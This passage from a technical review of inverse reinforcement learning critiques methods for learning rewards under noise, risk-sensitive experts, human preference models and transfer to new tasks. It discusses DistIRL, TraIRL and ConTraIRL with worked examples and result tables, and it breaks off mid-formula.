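Both bounds go to zero as the transition model improves, but they are loose. With 20 states, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is 1.8 and the second is 38.9, although no two values can differ by more than 20. The proof of the first bound counts the whole difference in probability once for every next state. Counting it once in total gives a bound of 0.18 in this example. In the simulated robots on which Zhan and colleagues tested the method, the states are continuous, so |S| is infinite and neither bound is informative. The second bound also doesn't measure suboptimality, because it evaluates each policy with its own reward.

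### Noisy robots and Atari games

The main experiments used the physics simulator MuJoCo, with random noise added at every step. The table shows the best scores on three movement tasks after training with 100 expert trajectories. DAC is an adversarial method that reuses old data and has no shaping term. GAIL and AIRL trained for ten times as many steps as the other two methods.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
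|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,489.6 | 2,385.9 | 2,789.9 | 993.1 | 2,820.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,120.5 | 398.1 | 556.0 | 615.9 | 1,108.3 |
| Walker2d | 3,295.4 | 956.4 | 1,740.7 | 416.1 | 3,311.0 |

The advantage was also large on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with only ten trajectories. With 1,000, it mostly disappeared, and DAC scored slightly higher on Walker2d (3,531.3 against 3,497.8). The Hopper scores are harder to interpret because three of the four methods scored far higher than the expert they were imitating. Gleave and Toyer cite an earlier finding that Hopper can appear competent with only a fixed positive reward for every step before it falls. A high Hopper score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the expert's reward.

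Without the added noise, the new method did about as well as the best alternative on four of five tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, it scored 6,509.8, compared with 10,102.2 for DAC and 13,498.6 for the expert. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their transition model couldn't capture the task's more complicated dynamics.

They also tested two Atari games in which the controls sometimes repeat the previous action at random. With ten expert trajectories, their method scored 323 in Space Invaders, compared with 148 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 445.5 for the expert. In BattleZone, it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for the adapted AIRL and 22,300 for the expert. These gains may come as much from the learned model of the game, which the AIRL baseline lacked, as from the shaping.

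A further test on noisy Hopper partly separated the effects of the new reward and the imagined data. DAC scored 2,007.1, the new reward without imagined data 2,694.5, and the full method 2,798.8, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. But DAC has no shaping at all, and no experiment compares averaged shaping with sampled shaping while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show how much the averaging contributes. The experiments also train and test each agent in the same environment, so they don't test whether the learned rewards transfer.

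### Luck in the clips that people compare

Learning from human comparisons raises the same question of whether to give people credit for luck. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) discuss it for the two models introduced earlier. In one, people judge a short clip of behaviour by adding up its rewards. In the other, they judge it by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

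For a deterministic clip, regret is the optimal value of the first state minus the sum of the rewards collected and the optimal value of the last state. If outcomes are random, this formula penalises good decisions that turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore add a correction for luck at each step, r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a), which is how much better things went than expected. This leaves V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which depends only on the decision.

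| Clip | Summed reward | Regret before correction | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble that wins | 10 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble that loses | 0 | 6 | −5 | 1 |

If people sum rewards, they prefer the winning gamble to the safe option 98% of the time. If they judge by regret, they prefer the safe option to either gamble 73% of the time.

If people ignore luck when they compare clips, a learner that assumes they compare summed rewards will get the rewards wrong. People then prefer the safe option to a winning gamble as often as to a losing one, so the learner concludes that winning and losing are each worth 5, as the discriminator did. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose people judge outcomes but the learner assumes regret, and half of the gambles in the clips win. Gambles then beat the safe option 49% of the time overall, so the learner values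 the gamble at almost 6 and, if a loss is worth 0, the win at 11.9. An agent with this reward accepts any gamble with a winning chance above about 50%, although the true threshold is 60%.

It is still unclear whether regret or summed reward better describes how people compare clips. Regret fit human comparisons better, and assuming it led to better policies, but those comparisons came from a deterministic grid world, so none of the clips involved luck. The two models differed there only in how they treated the first and last states. For example, a clip that ends just before a car hits a wall has a higher summed reward than one where the car escapes with a scrape, but it also has a higher regret.

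In random environments, Knox and colleagues tested only simulated preferences. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

Marklund and Van Roy's proposed score, which also values a clip's final state, partly protects against choosing the wrong model. A learner that uses it still recovers a suitable reward if people merely sum rewards. If people judge by regret, the learner recovers a suitable reward only when both it and the person have correct beliefs about the environment. Even with correct beliefs, the learner can't tell from a gamble at even odds what a win is worth once the odds change.

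If designers can influence how people judge, regret is an attractive basis for comparisons in a fixed environment. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret comparisons identify a reward with the right optimal policies even if people never make mistakes, while error-free comparisons of summed rewards may not. For transfer, however, error-free regret comparisons show only that a win is worth less than 12, given that a loss is worth 0. This doesn't settle what the agent should do with a 90% chance of winning, when it should gamble if a win is worth more than 6.67. Noisy comparisons of outcomes could reveal the separate values of a win (10) and a loss (0), which would let the agent choose correctly at any odds.

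## Does learning distributions instead of averages help?

The experts so far have cared only about their average return, apart from a bonus for randomness. Many real experts also care about risk. A driver may take a slightly slower road on every trip to avoid a rare crash, even if the faster road is better on average. A learner that assumes the expert maximises an average has to explain this caution through the reward, and the reward it infers may be wrong in a new task.

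### One gamble or two

Suppose a gamble gives 10 or 0 points with equal chance, and the alternative is 2 points for certain. The expert judges a plan by its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.5, which is the average of the worst half of its possible total returns. At level 0.05, it would be the average of the worst 5%.

If the choice comes once, the expert refuses the gamble, because the worst half of its outcomes is 0 and the sure option gives 2. If the choice comes twice, gambling both times returns 0 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and 20 with probability 1/4. The worst half is then the zeros and half of the tens, and its average is 5. Taking the sure option twice gives only 4, so the expert gambles.

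A learner that sees the single refusal and assumes the expert maximises the average will infer that the gamble is worth less than 2. Averages add up, so two gambles are worth less than 4, and the learner wrongly predicts two refusals. Using the gamble's true average of 5 also fails, because the learner would then predict that the expert accepts the single gamble.

Watching more single choices wouldn't reveal the mistake, even if the chance of winning varied. This expert takes a single gamble over the sure 2 points whenever the chance of winning is above 60%, and so does an expert who maximises the average but values a win at only 3.33. Their behaviour differs only when returns add up.

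The expert's choices also depend on when it judges the risk. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares several ways of applying CVaR to a sequence of decisions. The calculation above is the "precommitted" version, which judges the total return from the start. The "nested" version works backwards and replaces each later stage with its CVaR before judging the earlier one. In the repeated gamble, this makes the last choice worth 2. Gambling first then has a worst half of 0 + 2 = 2, against 4 for taking the sure option, so the nested expert refuses the gamble both times.

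An expert might also plan to gamble twice but judge the risk afresh at the second choice. The gamble then looks as bad as it did in the single case, so the expert switches to the sure option. The total is either 2 or 12, and the worst half of outcomes averages 2, which is lower than under either consistent plan.

Nested CVaR can be very pessimistic. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each of four stages gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At level 0.1, the nested CVaR is −1 for each stage and −4 overall, although the chance of getting −1 at all four stages is only 1 in 10,000. The precommitted CVaR of the same total is about 0.9.

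### A belief, a random reward or a random return

Researchers use "distributional" to mean several different things, which are easy to confuse because they all involve a distribution over rewards or returns.

A learner may be unsure about a fixed reward. For example, it may believe that a fall costs the delivery robot either 10 or 50 points. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, expresses this uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior p₀, which gives the plausibility of each reward before any data, and multiplies it by the probability that an expert with that reward would have produced the demonstrations D:

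p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) p₀(r)

The posterior over rewards narrows as informative data arrive. If the prior treats the penalty for a fall as independent of the other rewards, demonstrations on a dry floor never change the learner's belief about that penalty.

The reward may also be random. Some falls scratch the robot's casing and others break its arm, so the penalty for falling varies. The learner can't remove this variation by collecting more data.

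A policy's return can be random even when every reward is fixed and known, as with the robot's short route on the wet floor.

Treating uncertainty about a fixed reward as randomness in the reward can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a gamble pays either 10 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. If it has to commit to two plays in advance, the total is 0 or 20, so the worst half of outcomes averages 0 and a cautious agent refuses. If the payment is instead drawn afresh for each play, the worst half averages 5 and the agent accepts. A mistaken belief about a fixed payment affects both plays in the same way, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other, as it can with independent draws.

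*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty that comes from scarce data. Its method learns rewards from people's comparisons of trajectories, and some trajectories appear in far fewer comparisons than others. A trajectory that won 3 of 4 comparisons and one that won 75 of 100 have the same success rate, but the first rate is much less certain. The method represents this uncertainty with a beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. If the parameters are the raw counts, the standard deviation of the estimated winning probability is 0.19 for the first trajectory and 0.04 for the second.

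They then train a policy to maximise CVaR under the resulting reward distribution, so it avoids behaviour that people have rarely judged. This method did better than others in point mazes and robot control, especially in the worst cases. The policy's caution comes from the learner's uncertainty, and may differ from the caution of the people whose preferences it learned.

### Comparing whole return distributions

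Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn random rewards from recorded demonstrations, without a simulator. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's. Their method, DistIRL, asks for first-order stochastic dominance. A return X dominates a return Y if, for every threshold z,

P(X ≤ z) ≤ P(Y ≤ z)

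This means X is never more likely than Y to fall below any level. Dominance holds exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for every utility function that never decreases, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

DistIRL measures violations of dominance by comparing quantiles. The quantile F⁻¹(v) is the level that a return stays at or below with probability v. If E is the expert and π the current policy, the loss is

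L = ∫₀¹ max(F_π⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v), 0) dv

For example, suppose the expert's return is always 5 and the policy's is 10 or 0 with equal chance. The averages are the same, so a method that matches averages has nothing to correct. But the policy's upper half is 5 points above the expert's, so the loss is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. To estimate the loss, the algorithm samples returns for both, sorts them, and compares the returns that have the same rank.

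The demonstrations don't include rewards, so the algorithm samples rewards for both the expert and the policy from its own reward model. This model is a neural network that outputs a distribution over rewards for each state and action. One version uses a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, and the network outputs its centre, width and skew.

The training objective for this model comes from variational inference, a way of approximating a posterior that is too hard to calculate. Wu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are more probable under rewards with a small dominance loss, in proportion to exp(−L). They then choose the reward distribution q that minimises

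E_q[L] + KL(q ‖ p₀)

where the KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior p₀. Formally, q is a belief about the reward. The algorithm, however, draws a new reward from q at every step, as if the reward itself were random. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the width of q should match the real variation in rewards.

Dominance is also hard for a cautious expert to achieve. In the single gamble, the expert who takes 2 points doesn't dominate a policy that gambles, because the gamble pays 10 half the time. Under the true rewards, the loss is 0.5 × 8 = 4, although the expert chose perfectly by its own standard. Reducing the value of a win from 10 to 2 would remove the loss. As long as the policy sometimes gambles, undervaluing a win lowers the loss, though by less as the policy becomes more cautious during training.

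### Training a cautious policy

In the original objective, the policy tries to raise its return wherever it exceeds the expert's. Wu and colleagues found this intractable and replaced it with a distortion risk measure, which is a weighted average of quantiles:

M(Z) = ∫₀¹ F_Z⁻¹(v) w(v) dv

For CVaR at level α, the weight w is 1/α for quantiles below α and 0 for the rest. One return dominates another exactly when it scores at least as high under every such measure. DistIRL uses only one measure, which the designer chooses in advance. In the main experiments, that measure is the average of the worst 5% of returns.

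Each training round updates three neural networks. A critic learns the quantiles of the return, the policy shifts towards actions with a better CVaR, and the reward model reduces its loss. The policy follows the usual softmax rule with M in place of the Q-value.

Without a simulator, the algorithm can't determine where the policy's actions would lead. To estimate the policy's return, it keeps the expert's recorded states and replaces only the actions. The reward learned for an action may therefore reflect where that action led, which would entangle the reward with the environment's dynamics, a problem Fu and colleagues tried to avoid.

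Wu and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point of the reward objective, where small changes to the reward model no longer help. The average squared gradient is roughly proportional to 1/√K after K rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The proof assumes bounded rewards and an exact policy update at each round. It also relies on nested risk, whereas the objective applies the risk measure to the total return. In the repeated gamble, the two lead to opposite choices.

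A stationary point may also be uninformative. Suppose the prior is the same for every state and action, and the reward model equals the prior. If no action can end an episode early, every policy then has the same return distribution. The dominance loss and the KL penalty are both zero, their minimum, so only the bonus for randomness distinguishes policies. The objective as written therefore has a solution in which the policy acts at random and ignores the expert.

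Training doesn't seem to end at this solution in practice, since the learned policies imitate the expert well. One reason may be that the experiments weight the pull towards the prior by only 0.01. But the convergence theorem can't rule the solution out.

### Can behaviour reveal the spread?

A risk-neutral expert chooses actions by their average reward, so adding zero-mean noise to the rewards never changes its behaviour. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore contain no information about the spread of rewards. Any spread in the learned reward must come from the prior or other assumptions.

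A cautious expert's choices depend on the spread of rewards, but only in combination with the average. Suppose the expert chooses once, rewards follow normal distributions, and the expert maximises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Each option's score is then its mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. A reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.52, and a fixed reward of −1.06 all score about −1.06, so the expert would treat them alike. Of all the normal distributions with this score, the closest to a standard normal prior has a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. A learner that relies on the prior would therefore get both the mean and the standard deviation wrong in all three cases.

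Longer tasks can help because the mean of a sum of independent rewards grows faster than its standard deviation. Four independent draws from the reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 have a total mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the total scores about −0.1. Four fixed rewards of −1.06 score about −4.3. A learner that saw the expert choose between long and short sequences could tell the random reward from the fixed one if it knew how the expert judged risk.

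Wu and colleagues describe the reward they recover as compatible with the demonstrations, given the prior, the type of distribution and the dominance criterion, rather than as the unique true reward. They also treat the rewards of different states and actions as independent, so their model can't represent a shared cause that lowers many rewards at once.

### A grid, mice and simulated robots

Wu and colleagues first tested DistIRL on a 5 × 5 grid with two goals. One goal gave a reliable reward, while the other's reward had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in nine of its ten demonstrations. DistIRL found both goals and the high variance at the unreliable one. Bayesian IRL recovered the average rewards reasonably well, but missed the variance and assigned high rewards to a corner that had none.

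The nine-to-one preference would also fit a risk-neutral expert who considered the unreliable goal worse on average. DistIRL attributed the preference to variance because its policy step correctly assumed a risk-averse expert. The experiment shows that the method can use a correct assumption about the expert's attitude to risk, but does not show that it can infer that attitude.

A second test used recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit reward. Earlier researchers had divided the behaviour into short units, such as sniffing and grooming, and recorded dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain linked to reward. Wu and colleagues used ten of these units as states and treated the next unit as the action. From 159 sequences, they inferred a reward distribution for each transition and compared it with the dopamine measurements.

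The average learned reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, which corresponds to roughly 9% of the variance. The skew-normal version of DistIRL had the highest correlation of the methods tested, and it matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than Bayesian IRL did. But part of the learned shape was assumed, because Wu and colleagues chose a skewed distribution based on earlier findings about dopamine, which they describe as left-skewed. They call the distributions in their own data "often right-skewed and multimodal", and a skew-normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't reproduce the multimodal ones. The correlation suggests that behaviour contains some information about the dopamine signal, but dopamine may not be the reward the mice were pursuing.

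The largest tests used simulated robots with rare penalties. HalfCheetah, a running robot, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step where it exceeded a speed limit. Hopper risked losing 50 points for leaning too far, and Walker2d risked losing 30. The experts had trained to maximise CVaR, and each method received ten demonstrations. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
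|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL, Gaussian rewards | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| DistIRL, quantile rewards | 3,294 | 747 | 1,211 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL with Gaussian rewards came close to the expert on all three tasks. (For the same setting, an appendix lists its HalfCheetah score as 3,540, which is the expert's score in the main table.) The comparison with Offline ML-IRL is less informative, because that method relied on a transition model trained on data from risk-neutral behaviour, which didn't match the new demonstrations.

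Average scores also don't show whether a policy avoids bad outcomes, so Wu and colleagues compared return distributions on HalfCheetah over 200 trajectories. DistIRL inferred a distribution much closer to the expert's than Bayesian IRL's, including in its spread and skew.

### Which part of the method helps?

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of DistIRL one at a time on HalfCheetah, this time with skewed random rewards and a risk-averse expert. They rescaled the scores so that the worst version got 0 and the best got 1.

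| Reward model | Critic | What the reward step compares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Quantiles | Whole distributions | 1.00 |
| Random | Average | Whole distributions | 0.67 |
| Random | Average | Averages | 0.33 |
| Random | Quantiles | Averages | 0.22 |
| Fixed | Average | Averages | 0.22 |
| Fixed | Quantiles | Averages | 0.00 |

Comparing whole distributions made the biggest difference. Giving the learner a random reward model helped much less when the learner still compared only averages. The benefit of the quantile critic is less certain, because the version that scored 0.67 varied by 0.31 between runs.

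The designer's choice of risk measure mattered too. On HalfCheetah with rare penalties, DistIRL scored about 3,540 when it maximised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and 2,851 when it used the worst 90%, which is almost risk-neutral. With two risk-seeking measures it scored 1,755 and 445. Wu and colleagues conclude that the exact measure is unimportant as long as it is fairly close to the expert's attitude to risk. But someone who has only the demonstrations may not know that attitude.

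They also tried standard versions of the tasks with fixed rewards. DistIRL had the highest scores on Hopper (3,411) and Walker2d (4,570), though Offline ML-IRL was close behind on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, DistIRL scored only 7,779, compared with 11,231 for Offline ML-IRL, which had additional data. When DistIRL had the same amount of data, it scored 11,239. The method can therefore imitate well when rewards have no spread to learn, so a high score is not evidence that it has found the right spread.

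In all of these experiments, the policies imitate the expert in the environment where the demonstrations came from, so whether DistIRL's rewards transfer to new dynamics is untested. Villin and colleagues did test their rewards under unseen dynamics, but with experts that maximized only average return plus a bonus for randomness.

Learned reward distributions may not transfer, because a random reward that depends on the state and action can include randomness that comes from the environment. If the learner describes the gamble as an action that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, the odds become part of the reward. When the chance of winning rises to 75%, the worst half of outcomes averages 5 and the expert accepts. An agent with the old reward distribution still expects the worst half to average 0, so it refuses.

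### Learning the attitude to risk

DistIRL assumes an attitude to risk and infers the reward. The opposite approach assumes that the reward is known and infers the attitude.

In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) ask people to choose between two gambles with known outcomes and probabilities. The person's risk measure is one of a finite list of candidates, and the algorithm updates each candidate's probability after every answer. It allows for mistakes, such as those people make when they are tired or nearly indifferent between the gambles.

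Suppose the candidates are the average of the worst half and the average of the worst quarter. If the gamble wins with probability 0.7, the worst half averages 4 and the worst quarter averages 0, so asking whether the person prefers the gamble to a certain 2 points helps to distinguish the candidates. Liu and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two candidates that aren't multiples of each other, and that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions. This works because the person and the learner agree on how much each outcome is worth. In IRL, the learner is usually trying to find those values.

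*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) extends the idea to tasks with several steps. It models an expert who maximises E[U(G)], where G is the total return and U is an increasing utility function. The expert is risk-neutral if U is a straight line and risk-averse if U flattens at higher returns. The learner knows the reward and infers U.

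Such an expert may act differently in the same state depending on how much it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble if they already have €1,000. When they asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step task, 10 gave answers that depended on earlier earnings. The group was small and unrepresentative, but none of the standard models of an expert allows for such behaviour unless the state includes past earnings.

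The repeated gamble shows how such an expert can differ from one who uses CVaR. Let utility rise by 2.6 for each of the first 2 points and by 0.6 for each point after that. The utility expert refuses a single gamble, because the sure 2 points have a utility of 5.2 and the gamble's average utility is 5. If the expert chooses twice, it gambles first. After a win it gambles again, but after a loss it faces the same choice as in the single case and takes the sure 2 points.

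The expert with precommitted CVaR also gambles first, but gambles again after a loss. It is already in the worst half of its outcomes, so it now cares about the average within that half. A learner that watched only the first choice couldn't tell which expert it was observing and would mispredict what one of them does after a loss.

If outcomes are certain, both experts choose the highest return, so we can't infer their attitudes to risk from their behaviour. Even in a random environment, a single set of demonstrations may not be enough. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit the expert perfectly and yet have no optimal policy in common once the dynamics or the reward changes. Seeing the expert's optimal policies for every possible combination of dynamics and reward does identify U, but this result is idealised and doesn't give the number of environments needed in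 practice.

Their algorithm for finding a utility that fits, TRACTOR-UL, starts with a guess and computes the best policy for it in each environment. It then lowers the utility of returns that this policy produces more often than the expert does, raises the utility of those it produces less often, and repeats. It doesn't learn the reward and the utility together, which is harder. In the single gamble, either valuing a win at 3.33 or disliking risk would explain the refusals, so a method that learned both would need demonstrations that distinguish these explanations.

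Ignoring risk can also distort other conclusions about behaviour. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a task with two decisions per round and changing chances of reward. A model with CVaR fitted about 40% of them better than a model based on averages, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and many of these people were strongly risk-averse. When Gagne and Dayan fitted the model based on averages to simulated risk-averse choices, the results wrongly indicated that the agents learned slowly or tended to repeat their choices.

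### Copying the return distribution

An agent that will work in the same environment as the expert may not need an explanation for the expert's caution. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train a policy whose return distribution is as close as possible to the expert's. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between quantiles of equal rank. Unlike the dominance loss, it counts gaps in both directions. If the distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α. In the paper's main setting, the learner is given the reward.

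Copying how often the expert takes each action in each state isn't enough to match the expert's risk. In the repeated gamble, one of the best plans for the expert with precommitted CVaR is to gamble first, then take the sure option after a win and gamble again after a loss. This plan's average return is 8.5, and the worst half of its returns averages 5. If the state doesn't record the first result, a policy that depends only on the state can gamble first and then gamble again half the time. It takes each action as often as the expert and also averages 8.5, but the worst half of its returns averages only 3.5.

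Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the policy depend on the reward collected so far, rounded to a grid to keep the number of cases manageable. One of their algorithms, RS-BC, is behavioural cloning with this extra information. The other, RS-KT, also needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution, then solves a linear program for the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

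They tested both on 50 small random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, in which the expert's choices depended on its history. After 10,000 demonstrations, the average distance from the expert's return distribution was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.011 for RS-KT, compared with 0.068 for ordinary behavioural cloning. When the expert's choices depended only on the current state and step, ordinary cloning did best, with a distance of 0.003.

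If the reward is unknown, the policy has to match the expert's return distribution under every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations contains enough information for this when the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

A matched return distribution also depends on the environment in which the expert earned it. If the gamble's chance of winning rises to 90%, the worst half of a single gamble's outcomes averages 8 points, so the expert would start to gamble. An agent that still aimed for the old distribution would keep choosing the sure 2 points.

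## Can a learned reward be carried to a task with a different goal?

A new goal changes the true reward, so even a learner that had recovered the old reward exactly could reuse only part of it, such as the delivery robot's penalty for falling. The learner has to identify which parts of the old reward apply to every task, and someone has to supply the part specific to the new goal.

### Features that always occur together

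The usual way to split a reward is to write it as a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each feature φ measures something about the state, such as whether the robot is next to a laptop, and its weight w is how much that matters. A new goal changes only some of the weights. Abbeel and Ng could ignore the weights because matching the expert's feature totals was enough in the original task, but for a new goal the learner needs to know each weight.

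Suppose a robot carries coffee through an office. One route passes a desk where a person is working at a laptop, and an equally long route avoids the desk. With τ = 1, an expert who avoids the desk 98% of the time shows that passing it costs about 4 points. If the features are "next to a laptop" and "next to a person", the demonstrations reveal only that

w₁ + w₂ = −4

The weights on the laptop and the person could be (−4, 0), (0, −4) or (6, −10). In another office, the laptop lies on an empty desk along one route and the person stands beside the other. The weights (−4, 0) send the robot past the person, while (0, −4) send it past the laptop. If one pair is true and the robot uses the other, it loses 4 points on every trip. More demonstrations at the original desk don't help unless the person sometimes walks away and leaves the laptop there, and if that is rare, the estimate depends on a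 few runs.

The learner can miss a distinction in the same way when all its training tasks share a feature. If the robot carried coffee in every task, the penalty for moving past a laptop looks like a permanent preference. But the penalty may only reflect the risk of spilling coffee, in which case it shouldn't apply when the robot carries a book.

### An abstract reward from several tasks

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) presents TraIRL, a method that learns a reward from what related tasks have in common. It needs demonstrations from at least two such tasks. A neural network called an encoder compresses each state into a short list of numbers, the abstract state. All tasks share the encoder, but each has its own decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original state from the abstract one. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's abstract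 states from the learner's, and a small reward network learns from the discriminator. The designer then keeps the encoder and reward network fixed and trains a new policy in the target task, without demonstrations from that task.

Simulated ants with different legs disabled move their legs differently, but their torsos should move in much the same way. When Gui and Doshi varied each input in turn, the ant's abstract state changed most with the torso's forward speed. The table compares TraIRL with I2L, an imitation method built for changes in dynamics and the strongest of three alternatives on these targets.

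| Source tasks | Target task | TraIRL | I2L | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with the rear or front leg disabled | Both legs working | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant with legs 1 and 2, or 0 and 3, disabled | Legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Same | Legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |
| Robot feeding a person who is still or has tremors | Scratching an itch, with a goal bonus | −3.8 | −10.1 | −1.2 |
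| Same | Scratching an itch, without the bonus | −20.1 | −19.6 | −1.2 |

Only the dynamics change in the running tasks. The itch-scratching task has a new goal, and TraIRL's learned reward did no better on it than I2L's until Gui and Doshi added a bonus for reaching the itch. They gave every method the same bonus, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that TraIRL had learned something useful about moving a tool towards a person. But they specified the new goal by hand, through the bonus. They don't report results for a policy trained on the bonus alone, which would show how much the learned reward adds.

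A larger experiment used eight feeding and scratching tasks as sources and four drinking tasks as targets. TraIRL scored 25.0 to 29.8, compared with 20.1 to 24.4 for I2L and 25.7 to 35.7 for the expert. The targets differ less from the sources here, because feeding and drinking both end at the person's mouth.

The abstraction can't supply information that was missing from the source tasks. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both source tasks and was the only working leg in the target task. TraIRL scored 152, compared with 1,655 for the expert. After Gui and Doshi adapted the encoder with one expert trajectory from the target task, TraIRL scored 1,397.

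Under their theorem on transfer, a reward is transferable if the policy it produces in a source task visits abstract states similar to those the best policy visits in the target task. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because it doesn't cover policies trained on the learned reward in the target task, so it doesn't bound their suboptimality.

The results also depend heavily on tuning. For HalfCheetah, the target score of 5,835 came from setting one penalty on the discriminator to 10. With the penalty at 5 it was 3,989, and at 1 it was 3,228, both below I2L, although scores on the source tasks were about as good or better. Someone without the target's true reward would have had no reason to choose 10. The alternatives ran with their default settings. (An appendix also gives the best target score as 4,746 in its text and 5,835 in its table.)

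### Separating the goal from the dynamics

An abstract reward for running forwards is of little use to an agent that has to run backwards. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, therefore use two encoders, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. They train the goal encoder to give similar outputs for expert states that share a goal, even if the dynamics differ, and the dynamics encoder to do the reverse. The reward for a state s is

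r̂(s) = Φ_d(s) · z_d + Φ_g(s) · z_g

where Φ_d and Φ_g are the outputs of the dynamics and goal encoders, and z_d and z_g are their averages over expert states with the same dynamics or the same goal. The score is high when the agent's state resembles the expert's in both respects. Each comparison uses only states at the same stage of the task, so the method needs a label for each state's stage. Hand-written rules supply these labels, dividing each task into 20 stages.

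Each target task is a new combination of elements that appear in the source tasks. For HalfCheetah, these elements are three kinds of dynamics (only the front leg works, only the back leg works, or both work) and four goals (running or walking, forwards or backwards). Nine of the twelve combinations served as source tasks and three as targets. The table shows average returns on the target tasks as a fraction of the expert's.

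| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

When only the dynamics varied, TraIRL scored between 0.96 and 0.98, matching ConTraIRL. It fell to about half the expert's return when the goal varied too, which shows how much harder that case is.

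But Gui and colleagues gave every method in the table 20% of the states from an expert trajectory in the target task. On HalfCheetah, ConTraIRL scored 0.95 with 20% of the states, 0.53 with 10%, 0.27 with 5%, and 0.04 with none. No other method scored above 0.06 with none. So the separate encoders worked well when given some expert states from the new task, but did not transfer a reward to it without them.

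The Swimmer tasks show why such glimpses may be necessary. In the source demonstrations, each kind of dynamics occurs with only one direction of travel. For example, the swimmer with only joint 1 working always goes backwards. As in the laptop problem, the sources alone can't separate the effects of the joint from those of the direction.

Adding the two scores also cannot represent interactions between goals and dynamics. Suppose hurrying is worth 1 point to a robot carrying a parcel on a dry floor, a parcel on a wet floor or a full cup on a dry floor. The sum of a floor score and a cargo score must then also give 1 point for hurrying with a full cup on a wet floor, even though that may be the worst thing to do there.

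With a single encoder for both factors, ConTraIRL's score fell to 0.27 on Ant and 0.59 on HalfCheetah. Gui and colleagues see this as evidence for encoding the factors separately. However, SFM and PCIL score about 0.9 without separating them, so the separation matters more to this method than to the task. SFM copies the expert's feature totals and doesn't learn an explicit reward, so a high score in these tests is weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

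ConTraIRL's advantage was clearer with a simulated robot that feeds people, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar in one of ten positions. On unseen pairings of pillar position and goal, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for SFM, 25% for PCIL and 4% for TraIRL.

### A few demonstrations of the new goal

If the learner is going to see the new task anyway, a few complete demonstrations may be more practical than scattered states. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, combine them with many demonstrations of related tasks. Their reward, for a method called MPG, is

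r̂(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

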